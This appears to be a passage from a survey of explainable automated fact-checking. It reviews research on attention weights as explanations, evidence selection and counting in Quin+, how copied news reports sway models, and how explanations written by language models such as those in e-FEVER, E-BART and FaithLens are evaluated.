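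Jain and Wallace next shuffled the attention weights at random and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, where the word "waste" stood out in the attention display, shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but still give nearly the same prediction. For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same strongly negative output of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output.

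In the election table, for example, swapping the weights of "defeated" and "turnout" leaves the first number in the result at 0.76, because both values begin with 1. If the rest of the network used only that number, the verdict would be the same, but the display would point to "turnout".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding that attention weights agree only weakly with other measures, but they object to the altered weights. A network's attention weights are computed by parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, which does not show that any trained network would produce them. A second set of weights also does not rule out the original explanation, since attention may offer one explanation among several. Many alternatives are bound to exist when a network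 reduces a 179-word film review to a single number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests of their own. All four use classification with two labels, so they do not cover natural language inference or fact verification.

1. Fix all the weights to be equal and retrain. On a dataset of news topics, the F1 score hardly moved, from 0.964 to 0.960. In such a case the network does not need attention, and its weights explain little. On hospital records of diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
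2. Train the same network several times from different random starting points. If the weights vary a lot anyway, an adversary that changes them proves less.
3. Give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with weights from the trained BiLSTM, so the weights carry information about which words matter.
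4. Train a whole network to make the same predictions with different attention weights. Such networks exist, but their weights differ less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace found. In the simpler model, these weights scored only 0.700 on film reviews, though on one medical dataset they did as well as the originals.

Later work leaves the fourth test unsettled. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering and natural language inference. This could mean that attention is less arbitrary in those tasks, or that the method is too weak to find different weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) gives a reason to suspect the method. The second network has to reproduce the first one's predictions, including its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same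 patterns in the data. If it does find very different weights, they may be another good explanation of the same text.

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation has to do. A developer looking for ideas about a model's behaviour may be content with one explanation among several. Someone reading a fact-check takes a shaded word as the reason for the verdict, so for that reader Jain and Wallace's results are a serious problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter's position is not enough to justify CICD's explanations either, because they want researchers to test each model on its own data. Wu and colleagues did something close to the first test when they removed the scores for whole replies, and CICD's F1 score on Snopes fell from 0.846 to 0.815. The drop shows that attention contributes to the verdicts, but not that the highlighted words are responsible for them.

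### Removing the highlighted text or keeping it alone

Two measures test highlights directly and work for any method that produces them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence in its verdict when a researcher removes the highlighted text. Sufficiency is the drop when the researcher keeps only the highlighted text:

comprehensiveness = p(v | x) − p(v | x without h)

sufficiency = p(v | x) − p(v | h)

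Here x is the full input, h is the highlighted part and v is the model's verdict for x. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the election claim is refuted. If removing "defeated" and "Biden" lowers its confidence to 40%, comprehensiveness is 0.50. If those two words alone keep it at 85%, sufficiency is 0.05. If a model answers "refuted" to any claim containing "won", removing highlighted words from the evidence would not change its confidence, so comprehensiveness would be zero and we could tell that the highlights are unfaithful.

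A score can also be low even when the attention weights correctly identify what the model used. The election evidence gives the result twice, once in words and once in electoral votes. A model might rely on the first sentence but still reach the same verdict from the second if the first is removed. Sun adds that deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text.

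### Tests on FEVER

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) applied both measures to BERT and another network, BART, after training them on FEVER and SNLI. They masked or kept a growing number of highlighted words and counted how often the verdict changed. They compared attention with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input changes from blank to the real text, and with Shapley values, which estimate a word's average effect across many combinations of other words. Among single-word highlights, attention had the best comprehensiveness for BERT, and Shapley values had the best for BART. All three methods beat randomly chosen words.

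Attention did much worse at picking the words people consider relevant. For about 3,200 FEVER claims, annotators had marked which phrases in the claim and evidence are relevant to each other. Sun and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked these words, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Highlighted words on FEVER | BERT | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.1 | 57.6 |
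| Shapley values | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Random choice | 63.1 | 60.9 |

On BERT, the words that attention highlighted mattered to the verdict but matched human choices less well than chance. This could happen if the model relied on give-away phrases that people would not choose, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether such shortcuts caused the mismatch.

Highlighting pairs of phrases, one from the claim and one from the evidence, worked better in some respects than highlighting single words. Sun and colleagues trained a second model to predict BERT's verdicts on FEVER, with and without highlights in its input. Highlights chosen by attention raised this model's F1 score by 2.2 points when they were single words and by 5.2 when they were pairs of phrases. A reader also learns more from a pair such as "won" and "defeated" than from two separately shaded words. LOREN also uses attention over phrases,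 and a later system, CLUE, steers a model's attention towards such pairs to shape its written explanations.

### Tests where the source of the answer is known

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency estimate which words a model used by removing words from the text and measuring how its output changes. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested explanations on cases where they knew in advance what the model had used. They asked five language models questions the models could answer from memory, and then supplied passages with a different answer. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that word.

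Attention weights rarely picked out the right word. The researchers scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right word in the method's ranking. A score of 1 means that the right word always comes first, and 0.1 corresponds roughly to tenth place. Attention scored 0.147 with one passage and 0.162 with two, the lowest of the four methods. In a sample of failures across the four methods, the highlights often fell on punctuation, on words next to the answer, or on question words such as "what". When there were two long passages, attention weights also tended to be higher in the earlier one, even if the answer came from the later one.

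These failures also cast doubt on comprehensiveness. On a set of questions about capital cities, attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the five models, but the worst with Pythia-6.9B. A method can therefore do well when researchers delete the text it highlights and still be poor at showing where an answer came from.

MechLight, the most accurate method overall, also displays attention weights. Language models compute many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called attention heads. The standard method in this study used the most influential head in the model's last layer. MechLight searches all the layers for the head that contributes most to the model choosing its answer over the rival, and displays that head's weights. With two passages it scored 0.526. Much of the inaccuracy of attention displays may therefore come from showing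 the wrong weights. But MechLight must be given the rival answers beforehand, and it too became less accurate on long passages.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on question answering, using models with up to seven billion parameters, which is small for 2026. The method also needs a passage that contradicts what the model remembers. When a FEVER claim is true, the model may remember the same fact that the evidence gives, and Sun and colleagues describe such cases as an open problem.

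## Selected sentences as explanations in the Quin+ system

A system that shows whole sentences can also derive its verdict from them, while showing attention weights does not guarantee that the verdict depends on them. *Improving Evidence Retrieval for Automated Explainable Fact-Checking* (Samarinas, Hsu and Lee, 2021) describes Quin+, which searches a collection of text or the web, selects sentences that bear on the claim, and compares how many support it with how many refute it. Its verdict is "probably true", "probably false" or "inconclusive", which correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information.

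### Finding passages

Quin+ combines the results of two searches. One uses BM25, a standard formula for ranking passages by word overlap with the claim. BM25 can miss a passage that states the same fact in other words. The other search, called dense retrieval, uses a version of BERT to turn the claim and each passage into lists of numbers. It averages the representations of the words in each text and scores passage d for claim c as

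r(c, d) = φ(c) · φ(d)

Here φ(c) and φ(d) are the two averages, and the dot is a dot product, as between a query and a key in attention. Training raises a claim's score with its own evidence relative to its scores with other passages, so that texts with similar meanings score highly even if they share few words.

Samarinas and colleagues tested the searches on FEVER, then added irrelevant web passages to make the task harder. On FEVER, BM25 found 67.9% of the relevant passages in its top 20 results, and the combined search found 83.7%. With the web passages added, the figures fell to 53.9% and 73.3%. Quin+ cannot count evidence from passages that the search misses.

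### Choosing sentences

Samarinas and colleagues tried two ways of selecting sentences from the passages. The simpler one reuses the retrieval score, r(c, s), and keeps every sentence that scores above a threshold. It scores each sentence alone, so a sentence such as "He lost by 74 electoral votes" may score poorly against a claim about Trump if his name is only in the sentence before.

Sequence labelling avoids this by processing the claim and the whole passage together. A RoBERTa network labels each token (a word or part of a word) B if it begins an evidence sentence, I if it is elsewhere in one, or O if it is outside one. In the passage "Turnout was high. Biden defeated Trump.", where the second sentence is the evidence, the correct labels would be O O O B I I, ignoring punctuation.

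The table gives the precision and recall of both methods. Precision is the share of the selected tokens that belong to the correct evidence, and recall is the share of the correct evidence that the method selected. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). SciFact is a dataset of scientific claims.

| Method | Factual-NLI precision | Factual-NLI recall | SciFact precision | SciFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
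| Threshold | 66.12 | 90.29 | 43.30 | 92.36 |
| Sequence labelling | 94.78 | 92.11 | 69.38 | 68.45 |

Factual-NLI consists of FEVER claims and others generated from question-answering datasets. The researchers trained the labelling network on this dataset, so the score of 94.78 measures its performance on the kind of data it was trained on. On SciFact, nearly a third of the text the network selected was irrelevant, even after further training on that dataset. The threshold method missed little of the SciFact evidence, but more than half of what it selected was irrelevant.

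Precision matters more for a reader than for a FEVER score. The official measures consider the five highest-ranked sentences and count a claim as successful if they include one complete set of evidence. *Understanding the Impact of Evidence-Aware Sentence Selection for Fact Checking* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis) reports a selector that compares all candidate sentences with one another. It reached 86.81% recall on the test set but only 24.70% precision. Most claims need just one sentence, so a system that always returns five cannot be precise. It can still earn a good FEVER score, but a reader would have to find the one useful sentence among five.

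### From sentences to a verdict

Quin+ next compares the claim with the selected sentences, using another RoBERTa network trained for natural language inference. Samarinas and colleagues measured how well this network recognised supporting and refuting evidence when they gave it different amounts of text:

| Text given to the network | F1, supporting evidence | F1, refuting evidence |
|---|---|---|
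| Whole passages | 58.28 | 37.00 |
| Sentences chosen by sequence labelling | 64.34 | 78.47 |
| Correct sentences | 69.38 | 83.02 |

Selecting sentences more than doubled the F1 score on refuting evidence. Samarinas and colleagues attribute this to the network's training data, in which most premises are short. The selected sentences therefore help determine the verdict as well as explain it, since the network would often have judged the full passage differently.

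If S is the number of supporting sentences and R the number of refuting ones, the verdict is

- inconclusive if there are few of either kind;
- otherwise, probably true if S > R;
- otherwise, probably false.

A tie therefore counts against the claim. With five sentences for the claim and five against it, the verdict would be "probably false", although "the sources disagree" would be a better description.

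The best version of the whole system reached an average F1 of 58.22 over the three verdicts. Retrieving more passages sometimes lowered the score. With the combined search and sequence labelling, it was 57.24 for six passages and 52.60 for fifty, perhaps because the extra passages added wrong votes. But with dense retrieval alone, it rose from 52.83 with five passages to 58.22 with fifty.

### Twenty-one sentences against none

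In a demonstration using the top 20 results of a web search, Quin+ found 21 sentences refuting a claim and none supporting it, so its verdict was "probably false". Quin+ groups the supporting and refuting passages separately and highlights the selected sentences, so a reader can repeat the count.

At this level the explanation is faithful, because the verdict follows from the labels on the sentences. If the network had labelled 11 of the 21 sentences as supporting, the verdict would have been "probably true", by 11 to 10. Deleting any one sentence would not have changed the actual verdict, so no single sentence is the reason for it.

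The count does not explain why the network labelled a sentence as refuting. The network receives the same claim each time, so if the claim's wording biases it towards "refuted", that can affect all 21 labels. Twenty-one labels from one network are therefore much weaker evidence than the judgements of 21 people. Samarinas and colleagues suspect that biases in two of the network's three training datasets make models less reliable on real-world text.

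The sentences also don't identify which part of the claim is false. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the American health official Anthony Fauci had said that wearing masks outdoors is not recommended. Evidence could refute it by showing that somebody else was speaking or that the statement itself is wrong. Quin+ would add both kinds of sentence to the same total. A reader could work out the difference from the sentences, but 21 sentences is a lot to read.

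### Where counting goes wrong

Some claims, such as the one about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county, can only be checked by combining two facts. Neither of that claim's two evidence sentences entails it alone. If the network correctly labels both as neutral, Quin+ counts no sentences for or against the claim and returns "inconclusive", even though it has all the evidence. Samarinas and colleagues acknowledge that Quin+ does not handle such claims well.

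Counting also assumes that each sentence adds something new. In the demonstration, 21 sentences came from 20 search results, so at least one page contributed more than one sentence to the count. Different pages may also repeat one source. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) shows this effect with five databases that list where five researchers work. For one researcher, two databases correctly list Google and a third lists the University of Washington, so the right answer wins two to one. The other two databases copied the third, so when all five are counted, the wrong answer wins three to two. The majority answer is wrong for three of the five researchers.

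One remedy is to give a vote less weight if its source probably copied it, and more if the source is usually accurate. *Data Fusion* (2015) does this, and treats shared errors as a sign of copying because accurate sources will agree on true facts anyway. This works for databases that cover many of the same facts, but a search for one claim returns only a handful of pages, with no record of their sources' accuracy or shared errors.

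Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, looked for near-copies among 200,000 English articles and matched 18.9% of them with an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out most of the collection, including many articles that would have matched.

Replacing the count with a language model does not remove the problem. Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people, backed by either one report or three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three, and Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and it accepted none of the claims once the researchers added a note that the reports all came from one story. A fact-checking system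 would rarely have such a note. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that language models prefer information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals, but that repeating the less credible information can reverse the preference.

When Metales and colleagues kept only one report from each group of near-copies before judging the claim, phi4's acceptance of false claims spread by copying fell from more than half to 9%. But comparing the wording of articles caught none of the 600 copies that language models had rewritten.

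### A verdict from one sentence

The model in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) bases its verdict on the one sentence it is most confident about, rather than on a count. It learns which sentence to choose using only verdict labels, not labels showing which sentences are evidence.

The model pairs the claim with each sentence of a document in turn, and once with no sentence at all. For each pair, BERT produces one score for "supported" and one for "refuted". The higher of the two serves as the model's confidence, cᵢ. Each pair also has its own loss, lᵢ, which is small if the scores favour the correct verdict. Training reduces the weighted total

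L = Σ wᵢlᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident pair. Because the weights always add up to one, the model cannot escape the loss by being unsure about everything. It does best by being confident about the sentences that lead it to the correct verdict. Here is an invented example for the claim that Trump won the 2020 election, with τ = 1:

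| Sentence paired with the claim | Score for supported | Score for refuted | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden defeated Trump | −1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Turnout was the highest since 1900 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The total loss is 0.19, and 0.15 of it comes from the turnout sentence. Training can reduce the loss by making the model less confident about that sentence. If the model gave a verdict now, it would choose the first sentence and answer "refuted".

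Glockner and colleagues tested the model on a version of FEVER that supplies the relevant document and leaves out the "not enough information" claims. They compared the model with an ordinary BERT model that reads the whole document, and with a pipeline in which one network learns from labelled evidence to select a sentence and another gives the verdict.

| Model | Correct verdict (%) | F1 for the sentence | Correct verdict and sentence (%) |
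|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole document | 90.2 | – | – |
| Pipeline | 87.8 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| One sentence, trained without sentence labels | 90.1 | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| One sentence, trained with sentence labels | 90.7 | 91.9 | 83.9 |

Limiting the model to one sentence barely reduced its accuracy. However, without sentence labels, about 18% of all its verdicts were correct but came with a sentence that did not match the annotators' evidence. Some of those sentences may be good evidence that the annotators overlooked, since FEVER's annotations are incomplete; the rest are wrong explanations for correct verdicts.

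A model can select the right sentence and still rely on a shortcut. On the Symmetric test set, where a claim's wording gives no clue to the verdict, the model's F1 score was 65.1 without sentence labels and 67.8 with them, compared with 64.5 for ordinary BERT. It rarely chose the option with no sentence, so it usually selected some evidence but still performed badly. Glockner and colleagues call their explanations faithful at the sentence level, and note that the model may rely on only some of the words.

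Choosing one sentence suits claims that any of several sentences could settle. For the claim that Joan Crawford married four times, one sentence in her biography gives the number and another describes how each marriage ended. Either is enough, and Quin+ could count both. Choosing one sentence fails when the evidence conflicts. On film reviews, which often praise and criticise the same film, the model trained without sentence labels was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT. Counting sentences, as Quin+ does, is an attempt to deal with such conflicts.

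### Judging the retrieved evidence

These scores for selected sentences depend on annotators having marked the right ones. That is manageable with a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but on the open web many different pages can settle a claim. The first competition on AVeriTeC, the dataset of claims from fact-checking websites, compared evidence using METEOR, a measure that matches words. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim about South Africa's alcohol consumption relative to other countries. One system might find that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries, and another that the average person there drinks 7.1 litres. Both findings can be useful steps in checking the claim, but they share few words.

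Their alternative, Ev2R, has a language model split the retrieved evidence and the annotators' reference evidence into single facts. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference supports, and recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports. A separate network then estimates how probable the correct verdict is, given the claim and the retrieved evidence. The final score gives both parts equal weight:

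Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × p(correct verdict)

If the reference supports one of four retrieved facts, precision is 0.25. If the retrieved evidence supports one of two reference facts, recall is 0.5. F1 is then 0.33, and if the correct verdict has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.62.

The two parts of the score can disagree. For a claim that Nigeria receives the fifth-largest amount of money from citizens abroad, the country ranked seventh in the reference evidence and sixth in a system's evidence. Both refute the claim, so the verdict part of the score is high, but the ranks do not match. The difference matters only to readers who want to know the correct rank as well as the verdict.

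On AVeriTeC, Akhtar and colleagues found that Ev2R scores had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements of whether the evidence led to the right verdict, compared with 0.15 for METEOR. Adding redundant sentences barely changed Ev2R's precision and recall, while METEOR scores fell by 26%. Ev2R therefore does not penalise repetition, but it also does not reveal whether ten reports come from ten sources or one. The network that estimates the verdict is also an inference model and may use shortcuts.

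The next competition adopted the recall part of Ev2R. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) counted a verdict only if it was correct and the evidence had a recall above 0.5. The winner, AIC CTU, scored 33.17%. Human raters found nearly 80% of a sample of the systems' evidence mostly or very relevant, but 41% of it covered little or none of the reference evidence. A recall threshold can therefore reject good evidence because the annotators chose different evidence.

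*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to claims with images and lowered the threshold to 0.3. The winner scored 54.55%. Automatic scores for how well evidence covered the reference correlated at only 0.31 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 between human raters. In two of the systems, a language model wrote questions and answers as evidence, and it was unclear whether the answers came from the retrieved pages or from the model's memory.

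Every system in that competition gave all its evidence to a language model at once instead of counting votes. This allows the model to combine facts, such as the two about the Rodney King riots, but a reader can no longer recompute the verdict from the evidence.

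## Explanations written by language models, from e-FEVER to FaithLens

A language model that receives all the evidence at once can also explain in a paragraph how it bears on the claim, so the reader doesn't have to work this out. Russo (2026), in *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era*, cites research showing that well-grounded explanations of why a claim is false change beliefs more durably than labels do. However, a language model can write a convincing paragraph for almost any verdict, including one that another program produced.

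### GPT-3's summaries in e-FEVER

In 2020, Stammbach and Ash used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to add explanations to FEVER, and called the result e-FEVER. Their system had two separate parts, according to *E-BART* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2021). The first was an improved version of an older FEVER system, DOMLIN, which used one BERT network to retrieve evidence and another to give the verdict. In the second, GPT-3 received a prompt with a few worked examples and summarized the evidence as it related to the claim. GPT-3 needed no further training because large language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt.

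The dataset covers 50,000 of FEVER's training claims and 17,687 of its development claims. When GPT-3 treated the evidence as insufficient, it returned a standard "null" explanation. Brand and colleagues removed examples with null explanations from one version of their training data. That left 40,702 examples, about four in five, which could still include false explanations.

Stammbach and Ash also gave a verification system the summaries in place of the evidence sentences. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* reports that the system did well on FEVER's development set, and takes this as a sign that the summaries are good. The result does suggest that the summaries keep the information a classifier needs, but they could also contain the answer, because GPT-3 had the claim when it wrote them. For the claim "Janet Leigh was incapable of writing", the evidence is that the actress wrote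 four books, and GPT-3's explanation was "Janet Leigh was capable of writing." GPT-3 had already inferred from the four books that she could write, so a classifier only has to compare "capable" with "incapable".

When a classifier receives the summary and no other evidence, the evidence can affect its verdict only through the summary. *EX-FEVER* (2023) builds a system this way for more than 60,000 claims that require several facts. The system retrieves documents, summarises them as the explanation and then verifies the claim. In Stammbach and Ash's two-part system, DOMLIN gave its verdict without GPT-3's summary, so the summary cannot be the reason for the verdict, though it can still describe the evidence well. *EX-FEVER* also found that GPT-3.5 was better at writing explanations than at predicting verdicts.

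### Sentences from fact-checkers' articles

Atanasova and colleagues (2020) took their explanations from articles by professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact. They trained a network to pick out the sentences in each article that best justify the ruling. In one article, the fact-checker examines a politician's statement that a blowout in 1969 was the last "major" oil spill, and points out that far smaller spills have been devastating. A reader who sees the point about smaller spills learns that the problem is the word "major".

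In the design Brand and colleagues describe, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, turns the claim and the article into representations. One small network uses these representations to select sentences, and another uses them to predict the verdict. The designers trained the model on both tasks together, so each task can influence what DistilBERT learns. But the verdict network doesn't use the selected sentences, so a different selection would leave the verdict unchanged.

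Explanations that summarise a fact-checker's article are good partly because a journalist has already written the explanation. Zeng and Gao (2024) argue in *JustiLM* that summarising such an article oversimplifies the task. The article exists only after somebody has found the evidence and decided what it means, so a system that depends on one cannot explain a verdict on a new claim. *JustiLM* instead uses a language model to write justifications from retrieved evidence.

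The journalist's explanation also justifies the journalist's verdict, which may differ from the network's. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) similarly describes an early system for health claims as justifying the true verdict, and its own summaries of social-media threads as explaining the model's assessment.

### One network for both jobs

Brand and colleagues argue that a system with separate networks for verdicts and explanations does not describe its own decisions. Their alternative, E-BART, extends BART, which pairs a decoder with an encoder that turns the input into representations. E-BART checks a claim in three steps:

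1. The encoder processes the claim and the evidence.
2. The decoder writes the explanation.
3. The decoder runs once more over the finished explanation, and a small added network computes the verdict from the representation at its end.

The loss in training combines both jobs:

L = α × L_explanation + (1 − α) × L_verdict

L_explanation is large when the decoder gives a low probability to the words of GPT-3's explanation in e-FEVER. L_verdict works as it does in CICD, and α sets the balance between the two.

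This is the explain-then-predict order, but the verdict still does not have to depend on the explanation, because in the third step the decoder can use the encoder's representations of the claim and evidence.

E-BART gave the correct verdict for 75.1% of FEVER's development claims, compared with 72.1% for DOMLIN, whose retrieved evidence it used. Brand and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the stronger BART network and from the need to concentrate on relevant evidence in order to explain. Their own comparison favours the first cause. They trained two separate BART networks, one for verdicts and one for explanations, on the e-FEVER claims without null explanations. The separate verdict network scored 78.9% and E-BART 78.2%, so learning to explain lowered accuracy slightly.

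The quality of the explanations is harder to establish. E-BART's explanations scored 73.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, which here measures how many words they share with GPT-3's. Brand and colleagues point out that ROUGE does not necessarily measure quality. A perfect score would mean only that E-BART had reproduced GPT-3's wording.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on E-BART, concludes that generating the verdict and explanation together removes the need for separate tools to explain the model, but this would be true only if the explanations were faithful. The thesis has firmer evidence that E-BART's confidence can be made more reliable. Rescaling the probabilities it gives to its verdicts more than halved the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy. This helps users decide which verdicts to pass to a person, regardless of the explanation's quality.

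### Why agreement does not show dependence

Brand and colleagues also tested whether E-BART's verdicts and explanations agree. They trained a third network, the judge, to predict the verdict from a claim and its GPT-3 explanation. They then gave the judge E-BART's explanations and compared its verdicts with E-BART's own. Leaving out the "not enough information" claims, the two matched in 91.8% of cases, compared with 90.4% for the pair of separate BART networks. Brand and colleagues describe this as some, but not conclusive, evidence for joint models.

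The 90.4% matters more than the difference. The separate networks had no access to each other's output, so neither the explanation nor the verdict can have caused the other. The explanation and verdict agreed because both networks worked from the same claim and evidence. E-BART's explanations and verdicts could agree for the same reason, apart from perhaps 1.4 points, and even those points might come from representations that both tasks share.

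A judge can also infer the verdict from an explanation's phrasing rather than its content. Brand and colleagues trained another version of E-BART on e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to Bowman and colleagues' inference dataset. For a pair of sentences about a family at the beach, the model answered "neutral" and explained that "just because" the first sentence is true "does not mean" that the second is. Those words alone would reveal the label, even if the rest of the explanation were poor.

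Joint training does not guarantee that the explanation will agree with the verdict either. E-BART was given the claim that CBS aired the series *The Millers*, with evidence that the series ran on CBS, and correctly labelled the claim as supported. Its explanation was that *The Millers* aired on CBS but that "it does not say whether it was the network that aired it". Brand and colleagues present this as the model expressing that it had not found relevant evidence. But the evidence does settle the claim, so the explanation conflicts with a correct verdict.

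Conversely, an explanation can match its verdict when both are wrong. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked who helps a farmer. In the text, Christopher helps Kelly, who is a chef, and Angela helps Jessica, who is a farmer. GPT-3 answered "Christopher", explaining that Kelly is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly. When its answer was wrong, GPT-3 almost always gave a false explanation too, whether the prompt asked for the explanation or the answer first. An explanation that comes first may have led to the wrong answer, while the model must have fitted a later one to the answer it had already given, but the finished texts look equally consistent in both cases.

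That pattern is still useful to a reader who can check the explanation, because a false explanation suggests that the answer may be wrong. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) distinguishes "internal" faithfulness, which is what an explanation reveals about how the model reached its prediction, from "external" faithfulness, which is whether a correct explanation indicates a correct prediction. GPT-3's false explanations were informative in the external sense, but they don't establish whether its explanations reflect how it reached its predictions. Finding that out takes an experiment on the model, such as the tests researchers have run on CLUE.

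### Masking citations and asking readers to restore them

A reader can ask whether an explanation is supported by its sources, even if the explanation had no effect on the verdict. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) introduces a test for this, using 100 claims from PolitiHop, a dataset of fact-checked political claims with numbered evidence passages. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each received every claim with its correct verdict and a selection of the evidence, and wrote an explanation that cited passages by number.

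The researchers then picked one passage and deleted its number wherever the explanation cited it. Readers saw the claim, the verdict, the evidence and the altered explanation, and marked every sentence they thought should cite the chosen passage. Readers should be able to restore a citation if it is accurate.

One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time somebody shared a photograph of a sick boy. One sentence of the explanation cited a passage stating that Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares. In the researchers' illustration, the reader marks that sentence and a later one about how such posts help scammers. Precision is 1/2 because only one of the two marked sentences had the citation. Recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

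The masking test shows readers the whole explanation, which is an advantage over checking each sentence separately with a natural language inference model. A sentence that begins "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam", for example, makes sense only after the one before it.

Five people judged each explanation. The table gives their average F1 scores separately for evidence that people selected and evidence that the language model selected.

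| Model that wrote the explanation | Evidence selected by people | Evidence selected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The best score is 0.74, with a large standard deviation of 0.31. The readers may account for some of the shortfall, because when two passages make nearly the same point, as in the Facebook example, a careful reader could assign a sentence to either. But Xing and colleagues also found clear errors, such as Llama 2 copying "[1][2][3]" from its instructions.

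To check every citation, they replaced the human readers with language models. GPT-4 agreed most closely with the human readers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two inference models reached 0.34 and 0.29. Using GPT-4 as the reader, they counted an explanation as fully attributed if its citations reached an F1 of at least 0.6. Only 31% of GPT-4's explanations met that standard when people had selected the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had selected it.

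These percentages depend heavily on which model reads the explanations. For the same explanations, written by GPT-4 from human-selected evidence, the share was 66% with GPT-3.5 as the reader, 31% with GPT-4, and 19% with Mistral, a smaller model. GPT-4's agreement with people makes 31% the most credible figure, although GPT-4 was assessing its own writing.

Xing and colleagues conclude that human-selected evidence produces better explanations. Human readers found the opposite for GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to the readers checking only one passage per claim. That can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 also rated the explanations from human-selected evidence higher, by 0.69 to 0.62, when it checked a single passage per claim. Their broader finding, that many citations are inaccurate, does not depend on who selected the evidence. However, it applies to models from 2023, and newer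 ones may cite more accurately.

The test measures whether a reader can trace an explanation back to its evidence, which is impossible if the explanation has no citations, however fluent it is. It does not show whether a source is right. It also does not show how a model reaches a verdict, because the models received the verdict as input.

### FaithLens and the novice reader

Si, Wang and colleagues (December 2025) designed FaithLens, a language model with eight billion parameters, to detect statements by other language models that a given document does not support. They call such statements "faithfulness hallucinations", so "faithful" here describes a claim that agrees with a document, not an explanation that reflects a model's reasoning. FaithLens writes its explanation before its verdict. One of its two verdicts corresponds to "supported", and the other covers both "refuted" and "not enough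 information".

The training data came from another language model. Si and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 about 52,000 claims and documents from public datasets, and it produced its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each. Three filters then reduced the examples to about 28,000:

- The verdict had to match the dataset's label.
- The explanation had to make Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were going to train, more confident in the correct label. If the model gave that label a probability of 0.5 without the explanation and 0.8 with it, the example stayed.
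- The example had to help with varied cases. The researchers grouped similar examples, took the most central one from each group, and kept a candidate only if showing it to the model raised its confidence in the correct label for at least half of these central examples.

After training on this data, FaithLens went through reinforcement learning, in which a program generates several responses to each claim and adjusts the model towards those that earn more reward. The reward is

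R = R_verdict + R_explanation + R_format

Each part is 1 or 0. R_verdict is 1 if the verdict is correct, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout. For R_explanation, the program gives the document, the claim and the explanation to a "novice", an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and awards 1 if the novice reaches the correct verdict.

FaithLens's reward favors explanations that are useful to a weaker model, the novice, but does not check that the explanation led to FaithLens's own verdict. A response with the wrong verdict and an explanation that leads the novice to the right one earns 2 out of 3, the same as a response with the right verdict and an unhelpful explanation. An explanation that only stated the correct answer could also earn the point, if the novice then gave that answer.

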